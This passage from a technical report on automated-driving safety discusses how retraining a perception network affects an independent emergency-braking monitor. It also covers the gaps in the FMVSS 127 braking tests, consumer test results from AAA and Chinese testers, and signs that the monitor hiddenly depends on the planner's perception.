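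A fall in coverage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the vehicle is less safe. In the second row, the monitor has fewer failures to prevent because the driving system has learned to avoid the stopped cars. Retraining makes the vehicle less safe only if it adds more failures that the monitor can't prevent than it removes, as in the third row.

Terrosi and colleagues offer their experiment as proof that the effect exists and don't claim that it will be common in real cars. Their immature network crashed every few kilometres, and the set-up did not let the monitor cause crashes by braking needlessly. But the monitor had its own sensor and no learned parts, so the effect can occur even when a monitor does not depend on the learned perception.

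Measurements of the monitor alone, such as its detection range for dark targets, remain valid as long as the monitor doesn't change. But the developer has to remeasure coverage and joint miss rates whenever the perception network is retrained, using the new version's own misses. Terrosi and colleagues call for assessing the whole architecture together at every change, and acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing the parts separately. A manufacturer that updates its networks every few weeks therefore has good reason to automate the replay of logs.

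### The US rule for emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 will be the first US safety standard to require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and other light vehicles. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires AEB to work at speeds from 10 to 145 km/h (90 mph), but the tests cover a narrower range.

| Test | Car's speed | Target and light |
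|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, no braking by the driver | 10 to 80 km/h | Rear of a dummy car, daylight |
| Stopped car, driver brakes 1 s after the warning | 70 to 100 km/h | Rear of a dummy car, daylight |
| Pedestrian crossing, standing or walking along the road | 10 km/h to between 50 and 65 km/h | Adult or child mannequin, some tests in darkness |
| False activation | 80 km/h | Steel plate on the road, or a 4.5 m gap between two dummy cars, daylight |

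Other tests use a slower or braking car ahead. In every collision test, the car must avoid touching the target. In the false-activation tests, AEB must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver, so the gentle first response of 2 m/s² discussed earlier would pass. The steel plate is 25 mm thick, so a geometric detector should ignore it, but a radar may receive a strong echo.

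The Fords in the BlueCruise crashes were travelling at more than 70 mph in the dark. The fastest test without help from the driver is at 50 mph (80 km/h) in daylight. At that speed, the car needs about 56 m to stop under the assumptions of the RSS example. The test conditions also exclude rain, fog, low sun, dirty sensors and overhead structures. A system could therefore pass even if it can't distinguish a stopped car from a bridge, the problem that led Ford to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed.

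The false-activation tests leave out scenes like an overpass's shadow or guardrails on a bend. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for truckers, reports complaints of AEB braking for both. A federal investigation of some Freightliner trucks began with 18 complaints of braking for no obstacle, and some of those trucks stopped in the lane.

The rule is due to apply to most manufacturers from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying it to September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. The agency is still asking for comments, although its headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled. It says that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light, the two conditions that the BlueCruise crashes had in common.

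### What consumer tests show

Emergency braking has improved in these tests. In 2022, the American motoring organisation AAA found that four cars avoided a stopped vehicle in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph. According to Streetsblog USA (2022), the cars avoided it in about 30 percent of runs at 40 mph and prevented no crashes with turning or crossing vehicles.

AAA's November 2026 tests covered the Chevrolet Equinox, Ford Explorer, Hyundai Tucson and Tesla Model Y in 74 runs on a closed course. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) reports that all four avoided every collision in a standardised left turn. When another vehicle turned into their path, only the Model Y avoided a collision. The Tucson did not respond in left-turn runs without a turn signal, so its software apparently uses the signal to decide whether to brake. If so, a driver who forgets to signal would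 lose the protection, and a dependency graph should show the turn signal as an input.

In 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi and the state broadcaster CCTV tested 36 models in harder scenes, with 183 runs on highways, according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). Electrek (2025) lists six highway scenarios, including a stopped car revealed when the vehicle ahead changed lanes, a truck partly in the lane at night and an unlit car across two lanes. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X passed five of the six, according to Pakistan Today's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025). The Denza Z9GT and Aito M9 failed three each, and the Xiaomi SU7 passed only one.

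The ranking is weak evidence because, according to iChongqing, each model attempted each scenario only once. A car that avoids an obstacle half the time would have had an even chance of passing. In the city tests, 11 cars hit a child mannequin in one scenario. Electrek also reports that many cars kept driving after a crash until the human driver intervened.

None of these tests covers all the obstacles for which an independent channel is most valuable. FMVSS 127 uses only the rear of a car and upright pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, added motorcycles and tractor-trailers to its tests in 2024, according to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*. The Chinese highway tests included a boar. A manufacturer would still have to arrange its own tests for a trailer side-on across the road, an overturned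 truck, a person lying down, a pole, a chain across an entrance or a tyre in the lane.

Public tests also can't establish that the monitor is independent of the planner's perception, because they leave that perception working. If the planner and automatic emergency braking share a network that recognises the dummy car, the vehicle passes. Only a test that disables the shared detection can show whether anything else would have stopped the car.

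### Signs of hidden dependence

Logs and replays can reveal a shared input that the dependency graph left out. An assessor should look for these signs:

- **The monitor never fires when perception fails.** Find encounters where the driver braked hard for an obstacle that the main system had not reported. If the monitor was silent in all of them, it probably misses the same objects.
- **Its alarms follow the planner's confidence.** Replay one drive twice with identical sensor data and an identical planned path, but change the confidence scores the second time. An independent monitor should give the same alarms both times.
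- **Both get worse in the same weather.** Check the raw lidar data for the obstacles that both missed. If plenty of points remain on an obstacle, the fault is in the processing, perhaps in a shared filter. If the points are gone, the cause is physical.
- **Their errors match.** If both place a stopped car 40 cm too far to the left, they may share a calibration file or the object list itself.
- **A network update changes the monitor's output on old recordings.** If nobody changed the monitor, some of its input must come from the network.

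To show a hidden dependence, the assessor has to replay the same sensor data after retraining and check whether the monitor's output has changed. A drop in coverage is not enough, because the monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested had its own sensor and still lost coverage.
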